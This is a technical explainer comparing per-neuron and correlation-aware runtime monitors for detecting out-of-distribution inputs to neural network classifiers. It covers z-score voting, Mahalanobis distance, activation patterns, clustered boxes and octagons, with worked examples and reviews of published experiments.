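# Monitoring neurons one by one or together: does correlation between activations help detect out-of-distribution inputs?

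## How a neuron monitor works, and what correlation can add

A runtime monitor is a program that runs alongside a neural network and raises an alarm when an input looks unlike the training data. Many monitors compare the network's internal activations, the numbers its neurons output on the way to a prediction, with activations recorded on the training data. The simplest designs compare each neuron with its own record and count or add up the results. More elaborate designs also model how neurons vary together, so an unusual combination of values can trigger the alarm even when each value is ordinary by itself. Modelling combinations takes more memory and data, and experiments since 2018 have had mixed results on whether it catches more of the inputs that matter.

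Much of the interest in these monitors comes from automated driving and other safety-critical uses of machine perception. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) explain in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* that nobody supplies the right answer during operation, so a system has to look for mistakes indirectly. The network's own confidence is a poor guide. They trained classifiers on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and then gave them 10,000 pictures of clothing. The classifiers labelled around 4,000 of these pictures as a digit with a probability between 0.95 and 1.

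### Neurons, activations and unfamiliar inputs

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each made of many neurons. A neuron multiplies the outputs of the previous layer by learned weights and adds up the products to get its pre-activation. It then applies a fixed activation function to this sum and outputs the result, called its activation. A common activation function is ReLU, which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

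If a layer has 80 neurons, each input produces 80 activations, which together define a point in an 80-dimensional space. The training data form a cloud of these points. Monitoring means deciding whether a new point belongs to the cloud.

An input is in-distribution (ID) if it comes from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) otherwise. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) sorts the OOD inputs used in research into novel classes (a frog shown to a network that separates cats from dogs), covariate shifts (a familiar class, but with rain, noise or a failing sensor) and adversarial attacks (an input altered to cause a confident mistake).

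The boundary between ID and OOD is blurry. Guérin and colleagues tested an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and brightened the test images in steps. Accuracy fell from 93.7% on the original images to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. It is hard to say at which step the images became OOD.

People who deploy a network usually care more about whether its prediction is wrong than about where the input came from. Guérin and colleagues call an input out-of-model-scope (OMS) for a network if the network's prediction for it is wrong. A brightened photograph of a truck may be OOD even though the network still classifies it correctly, and an alarm would then only make the system less available. The network may also misclassify an ordinary test image, and even a perfect OOD monitor would miss that error. Guérin and colleagues therefore argue that researchers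 should judge runtime monitors by how well they detect OMS inputs. Many comparisons of per-neuron and multivariate monitors still use OOD labels, so a better score in them does not necessarily mean fewer undetected mistakes.

### Recording, calibrating and scoring

After a network has been trained, the developer builds a monitor by feeding the training data through the network again and recording the activations in one or more layers, often separately for each class. The monitor stores a summary of these activations, such as an interval or a mean and variance for each neuron, or a table of how all the neurons vary together. An early monitor, described in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018), stored the activation patterns of the training inputs in abstract form and issued a warning when a new input's pattern had no close match among them.

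The summary gives every input an anomaly score, and the developer then chooses a threshold above which the monitor flags an input. The usual method is to score held-out ID data, meaning data from the right distribution that was not used in the recording, and set the threshold so that the monitor flags a chosen share of it. In *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces*, Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2024) set theirs to flag 10% of held-out safe images. Held-out data matter because the network has already fitted its training images, and activations on new images may spread more widely.

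Once the system is running, the monitor scores each new input and raises an alarm if the score passes the threshold. The scoring rule can be very simple. *Gaussian-based runtime detection of out-of-distribution inputs for neural networks*, by Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, describes an earlier monitor from the same research group. It counts the neurons whose activation lies within about two standard deviations of their mean for the predicted class, and raises an alarm if there are too few. *RangeAD* (2026) presents a similar monitor that checks each activation against that neuron's own interval. In both, the result for one neuron never depends on the value of another, which makes them per-neuron monitors rather than multivariate ones.

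### Measuring detection

The false alarm rate is the share of acceptable inputs that the monitor flags. The detection rate is the share of unacceptable inputs that it flags. A stricter threshold raises both, so neither rate is very informative on its own.

One way around this is to vary the threshold over its whole range and plot the detection rate against the false alarm rate. The area under the resulting curve, the AUROC, equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input gets a more anomalous score than a randomly chosen ID input. An AUROC of 50% is chance level, and 100% is perfect separation. *In or Out?* (2023) defines the other common measure, FPR95, as the share of OOD inputs that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. An FPR95 of 30% means a detection rate of 70% at a false alarm rate of 5%.

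The meaning of "false positive" varies between papers because they differ on which inputs count as positive. *OpenOOD* (2022), a widely used benchmark, counts ID inputs as positive, so a false positive is an OOD input that the detector accepts as ID. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a benchmark built on medical images, counts OOD inputs as positive but still sets the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs. Swapping the classes doesn't change the AUROC, but it does change FPR95 if an author reads the definition literally. FPR95 then becomes the share of ID inputs flagged as OOD when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs.

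"False alarm rate" has a second meaning. When Hashemi and colleagues evaluate their voting monitor, they divide the number of false alarms by the number of flagged inputs, while the usual definition divides it by the number of ID inputs. Suppose a monitor flags 50 of 1,000 ID inputs and 450 of 1,000 OOD inputs. The usual false alarm rate is 5%, and theirs is 10%. If the test set had only 100 OOD inputs and the monitor flagged 45 of them, the usual rate would still be 5%, but theirs would rise to 53%.

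### From z-scores to the Mahalanobis distance

The variance of a neuron is the average squared deviation of its activation from its mean, μ. The standard deviation, σ, is the square root of the variance. The z-score of an activation x, z = (x − μ)/σ, measures how unusual x is in units that are comparable across neurons.

The covariance of two neurons is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive if they tend to be high or low together, and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. Dividing it by the product of their standard deviations gives the correlation, which lies between −1 and 1. For a layer of n neurons, the covariance matrix C is an n-by-n table with the variances on its diagonal and the covariances everywhere else.

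A Gaussian, or normal, distribution for a single neuron is the familiar bell curve, with density proportional to exp(−z²/2). About 95% of its values lie within two standard deviations of the mean. The multivariate Gaussian extends the bell curve to a whole vector x of activations:

p(x) = (2π)^(−n/2) · (det C)^(−1/2) · exp(−d²/2), where d² = (x − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − μ)

Here μ is the vector of means, and det C is the determinant of the covariance matrix, which shrinks as the cloud of points gets thinner. The quantity d is the Mahalanobis distance from x to the mean. The density falls as d² grows, so flagging inputs with a large Mahalanobis distance is the same as flagging inputs with a low density under the fitted Gaussian.

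If no two neurons covary, all the off-diagonal entries of C are zero. The inverse matrix C⁻¹ then has 1/σ² for each neuron on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the formula collapses:

d² = z₁² + z₂² + … + zₙ²

A monitor that sums squared z-scores is computing a squared Mahalanobis distance, assuming every covariance is zero. The full multivariate score differs only in that it includes the covariances. Hashemi and colleagues left them out of their voting monitor and named a joint Gaussian, scored by Mahalanobis distance, as the natural next step.

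### Two neurons with correlation 0.9

The smallest example needs two neurons. Let both have mean 0 and variance 1 on ID inputs, let their correlation be 0.9, and let the pair follow a Gaussian distribution. The points then form a thin ellipse along the diagonal on which the two activations are equal. The variance along that diagonal is 1.9 and the variance across it is 0.1. (These two numbers are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, its variances along the axes of the ellipse.) For this pair the squared Mahalanobis distance works out as

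d² = (x₁² − 1.8·x₁x₂ + x₂²) / 0.19

while the per-neuron sum is just x₁² + x₂².

Both scores need a threshold that flags 5% of ID inputs. For the squared Mahalanobis distance, a Gaussian distribution gives a threshold of 5.99. The per-neuron sum would have the same threshold if the neurons were independent. Because they are correlated, their large values tend to occur together, and a threshold of 5.99 on the sum would flag about 8% of ID inputs. Calibrating on held-out data raises the threshold to about 7.4 and restores the 5% rate.

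If an input has activations (1.5, −1.5), each value is an unremarkable 1.5 standard deviations from its mean, and the per-neuron sum is 2.25 + 2.25 = 4.5. But the two neurons almost always move together, and here they moved in opposite directions, so the squared Mahalanobis distance is 45. Under the fitted Gaussian, fewer than one ID input in a billion lies that far out. Cheng and colleagues illustrate their tutorial with a similar point, which is within the normal range of each neuron but well outside the ellipse containing most of their joint activations.

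At (2.1, 2.1), each activation is slightly more than two standard deviations from its mean, so a voting monitor with a two-standard-deviation rule counts both neurons as abnormal. The per-neuron sum is 8.82, which is also above its threshold. The Mahalanobis score is only 4.64, because when one neuron is at 2.1, a similar value for the other is unsurprising. Roughly one ID input in ten scores at least this high.

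| Activations | Each within 2 standard deviations? | Per-neuron sum (alarm above 7.4) | Squared Mahalanobis distance (alarm above 5.99) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, −1.5) | Yes | 4.5, no alarm | 45, alarm |
| (2.1, 2.1) | No | 8.82, alarm | 4.64, no alarm |

If both points are OOD, each monitor catches the one that the other misses. Because single points can mislead, the next example uses a whole population of OOD inputs, with the same variances and correlation as ID inputs but a different mean. Both monitors have a false alarm rate of 5%. If the OOD mean is (1.5, −1.5), the per-neuron sum catches about 27% of the OOD inputs and the Mahalanobis distance catches practically all of them. If the mean is (2.1, 2.1), the per-neuron sum catches about 58% and the Mahalanobis distance about 47%.

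Modelling the correlation therefore helps when OOD inputs break the neurons' normal pattern of variation, and hurts when the inputs follow that pattern further than usual. In this example the help is much larger than the harm, but that depends on the particular numbers, especially how thin the ellipse is, and may not hold for a layer with hundreds of neurons.

### How much information independence discards

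There is a standard measure of what a model loses by treating correlated variables as independent, the total correlation. *Synergistic Motifs in Gaussian Systems* (2025) derives it for Gaussian variables from their entropies, where entropy is a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The recipe is to add up the entropies of the separate variables and subtract the entropy of the whole vector. For n Gaussian variables with variance 1, the separate entropies add up to ½ ln (2πe)ⁿ. The joint entropy is ½ ln [(2πe)ⁿ · det R], where R is the correlation matrix. Most of this cancels, and what remains is

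total correlation = −½ ln det R

For two neurons with correlation ρ, det R equals 1 − ρ². If ρ = 0.9, the total correlation is −½ ln(1 − 0.81) = 0.83 nats (units of information based on the natural logarithm). For Gaussian variables, total correlation is zero exactly when the variables are independent. Statisticians use this property to test for independence, as *Sharp Berry-Esseen Bounds for the Log Determinant of a Gaussian Sample Correlation* (2026) describes.

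The number is also the average amount by which the log density of ID inputs drops when one replaces the true model with the independent one. This average is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true Gaussian and the product of its one-variable distributions, which *Revisiting Factorizing Aggregated Posterior in Learning Disentangled Representations* (2020) computes to prove the formula. In the example, the independent model gives a typical ID input a density about 2.3 times too low, since e^0.83 is roughly 2.3.

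A model that puts density where ID inputs never occur must accept a larger region to cover the same data. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the Mahalanobis monitor accepts an ellipse with an area of about 8.2, while the per-neuron sum accepts a disc with an area of about 23. The per-neuron monitor is clearly worse on this measure, since its region is nearly three times as large.

However, all of these figures describe only ID data, because the total correlation depends on R, which comes from the training inputs. A monitor has to distinguish ID from OOD inputs, so describing the ID data more closely helps only if the added detail captures a difference between the two.

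### Why the best test depends on the OOD inputs

*Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* (2022) follows the machine learning researcher Christopher Bishop in treating detection as a choice between two hypotheses, that the input came from the ID density p_id or that it came from the OOD density p_ood. The best score for making this choice is the likelihood ratio, p_ood(x)/p_id(x). According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result in statistics, no other score has a higher detection rate at any given false alarm rate. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, point out that the likelihood ratio is therefore also the best score by AUROC, and that it doesn't take into account how well the network performs its task. This is another reason why the best monitor for OOD detection can differ from the best one for error detection.

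The trouble is that p_ood is unknown. A fitted Gaussian, with or without correlations, estimates only the bottom half of the ratio.

In the two-neuron example, knowing the OOD distribution improves detection. If the OOD inputs have mean (2.1, 2.1) and the same covariance matrix as the ID inputs, the likelihood ratio increases with x₁ + x₂, so the best detector flags inputs for which this sum is large. At a 5% false alarm rate, it catches about 69% of the OOD inputs, compared with 58% for the per-neuron sum and 47% for the Mahalanobis distance. But choosing this detector requires knowing in advance in which direction the OOD inputs lie, and it would be nearly useless for inputs around (−2.1, −2.1).

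*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) shows that flagging low ID density gives the best possible AUROC if OOD inputs are spread uniformly over the space, because p_ood is then constant and the ratio depends only on p_id. In that case, the full Mahalanobis distance is the optimal score for a Gaussian layer. The share of OOD inputs a monitor misses is then proportional to the area it accepts, so the per-neuron monitor, which ignores correlation, would miss nearly three times as many as the Mahalanobis distance (an area of 23 compared with 8.2).

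According to *FLatS* (2023), most distance-based detectors implicitly make this uniform assumption. The paper shows how it can fail with a one-dimensional example, whose figures correspond to ID inputs from a standard Gaussian and OOD inputs from a Gaussian with the same centre and a tenth of the standard deviation. ID inputs are most common at 0, but OOD inputs are ten times as dense there. At 1, the ID density is lower, but OOD inputs essentially never occur. A detector based on ID density alone therefore wrongly treats 0 as more likely to be ID than 1.

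For some OOD inputs, the optimal detector also ignores the correlation. Suppose the mean stays at (0, 0), while the variance of each neuron rises from 1 to about 4 and the correlation rises from 0.9 to about 0.97. These OOD inputs vary much more along the diagonal than ID inputs do, but hardly any more across it. In the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, the cross term x₁x₂ cancels, leaving a constant plus 0.2·(x₁² + x₂²). The per-neuron sum is therefore the optimal detector, even when the correlation is known perfectly. At a false alarm rate of 5%, it catches about 34% of these inputs, while the Mahalanobis distance catches about 29%.

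*GradPCA* (2025) proves a "no free lunch" theorem, which states that for any detector and any ID distribution, there is some OOD distribution on which the detector does no better than guessing. With two neurons, for example, OOD inputs whose activations cluster tightly around (0, 0) get a score near zero from both monitors, so neither raises an alarm. The theorem doesn't establish how common such distributions are in practice, so that has to be tested with experiments on real networks.

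### Independence depends on the axes

So far the example has taken for granted that the natural coordinates are the neurons themselves. Other choices are possible. Rotate the axes by 45 degrees and describe each input by

y₁ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and y₂ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2

The first coordinate measures position along the ellipse and the second measures position across it. These are the principal components of the data, with variances of 1.9 and 0.1 and zero covariance. For jointly Gaussian variables, zero covariance implies independence, so the total correlation falls from 0.83 nats to 0 in the new coordinates. *Information Theory Measures via Multidimensional Gaussianization* (2020) works in the other direction. It starts from independent variables, rotates and rescales them, and gives a formula for the resulting total correlation.

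A monitor can check y₁ and y₂ separately, each against its own variance, without losing the information in the correlation. The point (1.5, −1.5) becomes (0, 2.12). Its second z-score is 2.12/√0.1 = 6.7, and the sum of its squared z-scores is 45. The point (2.1, 2.1) becomes (2.97, 0), with a first z-score of 2.97/√1.9 = 2.15 and a sum of 4.64. Both sums match the squared Mahalanobis distances found earlier.

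This holds for any number of neurons. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, write the squared Mahalanobis distance as

d² = y₁²/λ₁ + y₂²/λ₂ + … + yₙ²/λₙ

where yᵢ is the input's coordinate on the i-th principal component, measured from the mean, and λᵢ is the variance of the ID data along it. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, use the same form to make plain that the directions with the least variance get the largest weights, and Kamoi and Kobayashi's experiments trace much of the detector's success to such directions.

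If w₁ and w₂ are the z-scores on the two principal components, the squared Mahalanobis distance is w₁² + w₂², and the per-neuron sum is 1.9·w₁² + 0.1·w₂². The per-neuron sum therefore gives a departure along the ellipse's long axis 19 times the weight of an equally rare departure along its short axis. With more neurons, provided each has variance 1, the weights in the per-neuron sum are the λ's, so it mostly measures departures in the directions where ID activations vary a lot. The Mahalanobis distance counts every direction equally, relative to its own variance. Which weighting works better depends on where OOD activations fall in a particular network.

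A monitor can therefore check one coordinate at a time and still use the correlation between neurons. Checking each coordinate separately in the rotated space is a multivariate monitor of the neurons, because each principal component mixes all of their activations. Finding these components requires the full covariance matrix, which has n(n + 1)/2 distinct entries for n neurons, while a per-neuron monitor needs only n variances.

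The equivalence also depends on the Gaussian assumption, which real activations satisfy only roughly. ReLU, for instance, sets some of a neuron's values to exactly zero. When activations are not jointly Gaussian, neurons can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other. In one simple example, the first neuron follows a standard Gaussian and the second always equals either the first or its negative, with equal probability. Each neuron on its own is Gaussian, and their covariance is zero, so the Mahalanobis distance and the per-neuron sum are identical. On ID inputs, the two activations always have the same absolute value. An input with activations (1.5, 0) violates this pattern, but both scores are 2.25 and neither raises an alarm. Detecting this input requires a monitor that records which combinations of values occurred in training, information that a covariance matrix does not contain.

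## On-off patterns, boxes and octagons

Several monitors from 2018 to 2020 record a region of activation space that contains all the correctly classified training inputs, and raise an alarm when a new input falls outside it. They come from formal methods, the branch of computer science concerned with proving properties of programs, and don't fit a probability distribution. The region's shape determines how much dependence between neurons a monitor can store. The region contains some joint information if the allowed values of one neuron change with the value of another, but none if each neuron has a fixed interval regardless of the others.

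### On-off patterns

The monitor that Cheng and colleagues published in 2018 reduces each activation in a ReLU layer to one bit, which is 1 if the activation is positive and 0 otherwise, so a layer of 40 neurons turns each image into a 40-bit word. For each class, the monitor stores the set of words that the correctly classified training images produce. When a new image arrives, the monitor looks for its word in the predicted class's set.

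Many ordinary images produce a word that never occurred in training, so the monitor also accepts any word within a Hamming distance γ of a stored word. The Hamming distance is the number of positions at which two words differ, and the developer chooses γ. If the only stored word is 001 and γ is 1, the monitor accepts 001, 101, 011 and 000.

Cheng and colleagues store the words in a binary decision diagram, a graph that tests one bit at a time and merges the parts that words share. A lookup takes time proportional to the number of neurons, even when the set includes the near misses. In practice the diagrams can handle around 200 neurons.

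A set of whole words can capture dependence between neurons that a covariance matrix misses. Suppose three neurons produce only the words 000, 011, 101 and 110 in training, all equally often. Each neuron is on half the time and every pair of bits is independent, so the covariances between bits are all zero. The on-off monitor catches the word 111 because it never appeared in training, but a Mahalanobis distance computed on the bits gives it the same score as the four familiar words. The monitor loses this advantage at γ = 1, because it then accepts all eight possible words.

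The monitor discards magnitude, so activations of 0.01 and 100 both become 1. It also ignores how often each word occurred. Both losses matter for the two neurons with correlation 0.9 from the previous section. If their values are pre-activations with mean zero, the signs differ on about 14% of ID inputs, so all four words occur in training. The monitor therefore accepts every input, including the point (1.5, −1.5), which the Mahalanobis distance places far outside the ID data. The method needs many neurons to be useful. Forty neurons allow about a trillion words, and 60,000 training images can produce at most 60,000 of them.

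Cheng and colleagues tested the monitor on a 40-neuron layer of an MNIST classifier that misclassified 1.19% of its validation images. They reported how many images the monitor flagged and how many of those the classifier had misclassified. The last two columns of the table follow from these figures and the error rate.

| γ | Images flagged | Flagged images that were misclassified | Share of all errors caught | False alarm rate |
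|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% | 6.9% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% | 16% | 0.4% |

Random alarms would hit an error 1.19% of the time, so unfamiliar words are associated with mistakes. Raising γ makes each alarm more likely to be correct, but the monitor then misses most of the errors. All of these images were ordinary digits, so this tests the detection of OMS inputs rather than OOD inputs.

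The second test used GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes. The layer had 84 neurons, and Cheng and colleagues monitored only the stop-sign class and only a quarter of the neurons. They chose the neurons with the most influence on the output for that class, which in the last hidden layer are those with the largest weights. The other neurons could take any value, so the monitor could not capture any dependence involving them. As γ went from 0 to 3, the share of flagged images fell from 32.92% to 4.58%, and the share of alarms that pointed to a real error rose from 10.13% to 54.54%. These percentages fit a sample of 240 images, which would mean that the last figure is 6 errors among 11 alarms, too few to conclude much.

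Neither test compared its monitor with a per-neuron one. Checking the same bits one at a time would be almost useless, because nearly every neuron is sometimes on and sometimes off, but a per-neuron monitor could use the activation magnitudes that the on-off monitor discards. The results therefore don't show whether on-off patterns across neurons are more useful than the magnitudes of individual activations.

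### Boxes round clusters

An on-off word describes a sort of box that limits each neuron either to values above zero or to values at or below zero. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, fit the sides of the boxes to the data instead. For each class, their algorithm runs the training images through the network, keeps the activation vectors of the correctly classified ones, and clusters these vectors. It then records the lowest and highest value of every neuron in each cluster, and these intervals form the cluster's box. At runtime, the monitor accepts an input if its activation vector lies in any of the predicted class's boxes.

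The clustering method, k-means, starts with k centres, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. Since k must be set in advance, Henzinger and colleagues keep adding clusters until the relative improvement in the total squared distance from the centres falls below a threshold τ. A smaller τ gives more boxes, and smaller ones.

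A single box captures no correlation between neurons, so a monitor with one box per class is a per-neuron monitor. Boxes capture dependence only when the monitor uses a union of several, because the interval that applies to one neuron then depends on which box the other neurons fall into.

*Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) gives an example with five points in two dimensions. The first value is lower than the second in three of them, (0.2, 0.8), (0.1, 1.0) and (0.1, 0.5), and higher in the other two, (1.0, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.2). A single box around all five points covers first values from 0.1 to 1.0 and second values from 0.2 to 1.0, so it accepts (1.0, 1.0), which breaks the pattern because its two values are equal. Splitting the points into two clusters gives two small boxes, one at the upper left and one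 at the lower right, and neither contains (1.0, 1.0).

Several boxes can capture the dependence between neurons more closely than one, although each box still ignores the dependence inside it. Suppose that two neurons always have equal activations, anywhere between −2 and 2. One box around these points has an area of 16. If we cut the line into k equal pieces and draw a box around each, the total area is 16/k, and two boxes are enough to exclude (1.5, −1.5). But if the data vary in m directions, cutting each direction into k pieces takes kᵐ boxes, so the number of boxes grows quickly with m.

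Wu and colleagues measure how much the clustering achieves with what they call clustering coverage. They divide the single large box into a grid and compute the share of cells that the small boxes touch. In the example, the small boxes touch 7 of 25 cells, so the coverage is 0.28. A coverage near 1 means that the small boxes together accept almost everything the single box would, and so capture little of the dependence between neurons.

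They also varied τ from 1.0 down to 0.01 on an MNIST classifier, using 10,000 digits as known inputs and 10,000 pictures of clothing as unknown ones. With coarse boxes, the monitors missed many inputs they should have flagged, and smaller boxes greatly reduced the misses. In most cases, the number of correctly accepted digits began to fall only when τ was very small, usually below 0.1. For four of the ten classes, τ made no difference. The experiment comes fairly close to a test of dependence, because each monitor uses the same neurons and only the number of boxes changes, but it lacks a comparison with a single box shrunk to give the same false alarm rate. At the extreme, a cluster can contain just one training image, and its box then accepts only an exact copy of that image's activations.

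### Enlarging the boxes

A tight box ends exactly at the most extreme training values, so normal inputs slightly beyond them set off false alarms. Henzinger and colleagues therefore let the developer widen every interval by some factor. They can also compute the smallest enlargement that would bring an outside input into a box, which gives a graded score instead of a yes-or-no answer. On MNIST, with five known and five unknown digits, widening the boxes by a factor of 0.09 removed all the false alarms. On GTSRB, where each class had fewer than 1,000 training images, they used a coarser clustering and made the boxes 10% larger from the start.

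*LoRA-BAM* (2025) monitors fine-tuned language models by fitting a box to each cluster of activations in the small extra layers trained during fine-tuning. It widens each side of a box in proportion to the cluster's spread along that dimension, in order to let through paraphrases of questions from the fine-tuning data.

Enlarging the boxes weakens the dependence between neurons that clustering captures. Each neuron's interval grows independently of the others, and boxes that grow far enough fill the gaps between clusters. Raising the Hamming distance allowed in an on-off monitor has a similar effect.

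### What the box monitor cost, and where the on-off monitor failed

In their main experiments, Henzinger and colleagues trained networks on some of the classes in a dataset and tested them on all of them. They counted an alarm as correct whenever the network's prediction was wrong, so flagging a misclassified image from a known class also counted as a detection. On MNIST, the box monitor covered the last four layers, a total of 283 neurons.

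They also tried to build the on-off monitor on the same networks. It worked on a layer of 40 neurons but ran out of memory, at 8 GB, on a layer of 84. Cheng and colleagues had monitored only a quarter of the neurons in that same type of layer. On the 40-neuron layer, the on-off monitor took 48 seconds to build and 17 seconds to check 10,000 MNIST images. Boxes on four layers took 2 seconds to check the images and 8 seconds to build, not counting the clustering, which took another 159 seconds on average.

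The memory failure comes more from the decision diagram than from using joint patterns. The 2023 tutorial by Cheng and colleagues describes a later monitor that stores the words in a plain array and compares them with a new word in parallel on a graphics processor. At one bit per neuron, 60,000 words of 84 bits take about 0.6 megabytes.

### The octagon experiment

Boxes can capture a correlation only by splitting the data. Another option is to keep one shape per cluster and cut off its corners. An octagon, in this literature, is a box with extra limits on the sum and difference of every pair of neurons, so with two neurons it has up to eight sides. *Static analysis of ReLU neural networks with tropical polyhedra* (2021) describes how to fit the limits on differences by taking the largest value of xᵢ − xⱼ over all the points. Limits on sums work the same way.

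For the two neurons with correlation 0.9, the difference x₁ − x₂ has a standard deviation of 0.45. In 10,000 training inputs it would rarely go much beyond 1.8. The point (1.5, −1.5) has a difference of 3, so the octagon rejects it, while a box around the same data accepts it. But the diagonal limits always run at 45 degrees, so the octagon works best when the neurons have similar scales. If the second neuron's activations were ten times smaller, the equivalent point would be (1.5, −0.15). Its difference of 1.65 would be less than two standard deviations from the mean, and the octagon would accept it.

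A box on n neurons needs 2n numbers. An octagon's extra limits add four more for each pair of neurons, which brings the total to 2n². For a layer of 40 neurons, that is 3,200 numbers instead of 80.

Henzinger and colleagues compared octagons and boxes on MNIST. The octagons monitored a single layer (the last hidden layer, with 40 neurons, according to the slides for their conference talk). Boxes on four layers detected more novelties, raised fewer false alarms, and took 2 seconds, compared with 121 for the octagons. Taken at face value, these results are clear evidence against modelling pairs of neurons.

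But the two monitors also differed in how many layers they used: four for the boxes and one for the octagons. An input must pass the check at every layer, so extra layers can only add alarms. In a separate experiment with boxes alone, Henzinger and colleagues found that monitoring more layers mostly added correct alarms. When the network was trained on only a few classes, combining layers worked better than using any single layer.

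A fairer comparison is between octagons and boxes on the same layer. The paper includes this comparison in a bar chart but gives no figures for it in the text, which claims better detection than octagons only for the boxes on four layers. An octagon always lies inside the box round the same cluster, so if both monitors use the same clusters, the octagons flag every input that the single-layer boxes flag, and possibly more. In that case, the higher detection rate of the four-layer boxes must have come from the other three layers.

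Boxes on four layers raise at least as many false alarms as boxes on one of those layers, yet they raised fewer than the octagons. So the octagons must have raised more false alarms than boxes on the same layer, and the pairwise limits caused the extra ones.

A rough calculation suggests why. Suppose a cluster contains 1,000 training inputs. A new input of the same kind then has a 1 in 1,001 chance of exceeding the highest training value of any quantity that varies continuously. A box on 40 neurons tests 80 limits and an octagon tests 3,200, so a normal new input breaks an average of 0.08 limits for the box and 3.2 for the octagon. The actual share of false alarms would be much lower than these averages suggest, because violations tend to occur together in a few unusual inputs and ReLU outputs have a fixed minimum of zero. Even so, octagons need far more training data than boxes before they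 stop rejecting normal inputs.

The experiment therefore shows that tight pairwise limits cause more false alarms, but not whether the extra detections justify them. Testing that would require enlarging the octagons until their false alarm rate matched that of the boxes on the same layer, then comparing detection rates. Henzinger and colleagues report no such test.

The octagons were 60 times slower than the boxes, and the quadratic growth in the number of limits explains only part of that gap. If each layer had a similar number of clusters, octagons on 40 neurons would involve about six times as many limits as boxes on 283 neurons. The rest of the gap probably comes from the implementation or from differences in clustering.

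### Later ways of storing dependence

*Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) extends on-off patterns to record some magnitude by using several bits per neuron. Two bits can encode which of four intervals an activation falls into, and the monitor stores whole combinations of intervals. It can record that one neuron is high only when another is moderate, which an ordinary on-off pattern can't express. However, the Hamming distance no longer has a clear meaning, because the codes 01 and 10 stand for neighbouring intervals but differ in both bits.

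Cheng's main aim was to reduce false alarms. The robust version calculates how far each activation could move if the input changed slightly, and stores every pattern that could result. The monitor therefore accepts either on or off for a neuron close to its threshold, where the joint pattern was least reliable. On a laboratory race track, false alarms fell from 0.62% to 0.125%, while the detection rate stayed roughly the same.

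*Into the Unknown* (Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger, 2021), a follow-up to the box monitor, changes the axes by applying principal component analysis before clustering, so each interval limits a weighted mixture of neurons. Even a single box can then follow a correlation, for the reason given in the previous section. The new monitor had higher precision (the share of alarms that are correct) than the original on four of five datasets, for example 0.81 against 0.60 on MNIST. This comparison can't isolate the effect of the new axes, because the new monitor also replaced the in-or-out test with a distance and adjusted its thresholds during operation. In a more direct test on MNIST, the new monitor had lower precision without the principal components.

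*Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026) combines on-off patterns with boxes. For fully connected ReLU networks, the method groups the training inputs of each class by the Hamming distance between their on-off patterns, then puts a box round the pre-activations of each group. The anomaly score is the number of intervals that an input violates in the box that fits it best. Every neuron in a box still counts separately. But each box covers all the monitored layers, so an input cannot match one cluster in one layer and a different cluster in the next, as it can when every layer has its own monitor.

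## One Gaussian per neuron against clustered boxes

A box monitor raises an alarm if even one neuron falls outside its interval. In 2021, Hashemi and colleagues published a monitor that raises an alarm only when enough neurons have unusual values. It treats each neuron separately and uses no clusters. In their tests, it did about as well as the clustered boxes of Henzinger and colleagues, and sometimes better. Hashemi and colleagues called this surprising because their monitor ignores correlation.

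### How the neurons vote

To build the monitor, the developer runs the training images of each class through the network and computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each neuron's activations in the chosen layer. Each neuron then gets one interval per class, from μ − 2σ to μ + 2σ, which would contain about 95% of its activations for that class if they were Gaussian.

At runtime, the network first predicts a class. The monitor then counts the neurons whose activations lie inside their intervals for that class, and raises an alarm if the count is below a threshold. In a layer of 40 neurons with a threshold of 34, for instance, an image with only 30 neurons inside their intervals triggers the alarm. If the monitor covers several layers, each has its own threshold, and a count below the threshold in any one layer triggers the alarm.

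The number of neurons required to be inside their intervals has to be well below the total. If neurons were independent, all 40 would be inside their intervals for only about 13% of ordinary inputs. With 100 neurons, this would fall to 0.6%.

Hashemi and colleagues checked the Gaussian assumption by plotting histograms for twelve neurons, one picked at random from each of three layers for each of four datasets. They judged the fit very accurate for some and slightly off for others, and concluded that activations seem to be roughly Gaussian. Three of the four best-fitting histograms include negative values, which a ReLU neuron can't output, so they presumably show pre-activations.

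The monitor doesn't depend much on each neuron's values following a bell curve. In any distribution, at most a quarter of the values lie more than two standard deviations from the mean, and the developer can set the voting threshold from counts on real data. The more important limitation is that a histogram of one neuron doesn't show how neurons vary together.

### The comparison with boxes

Hashemi and colleagues ran the tests on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, using the network designs from the box experiments. They trained each network on the first k classes of a dataset and treated the remaining classes as OOD. For example, they trained one network on the digits 0 to 5 and used the digits 6 to 9 as OOD inputs. Both monitors covered all the fully connected hidden layers.

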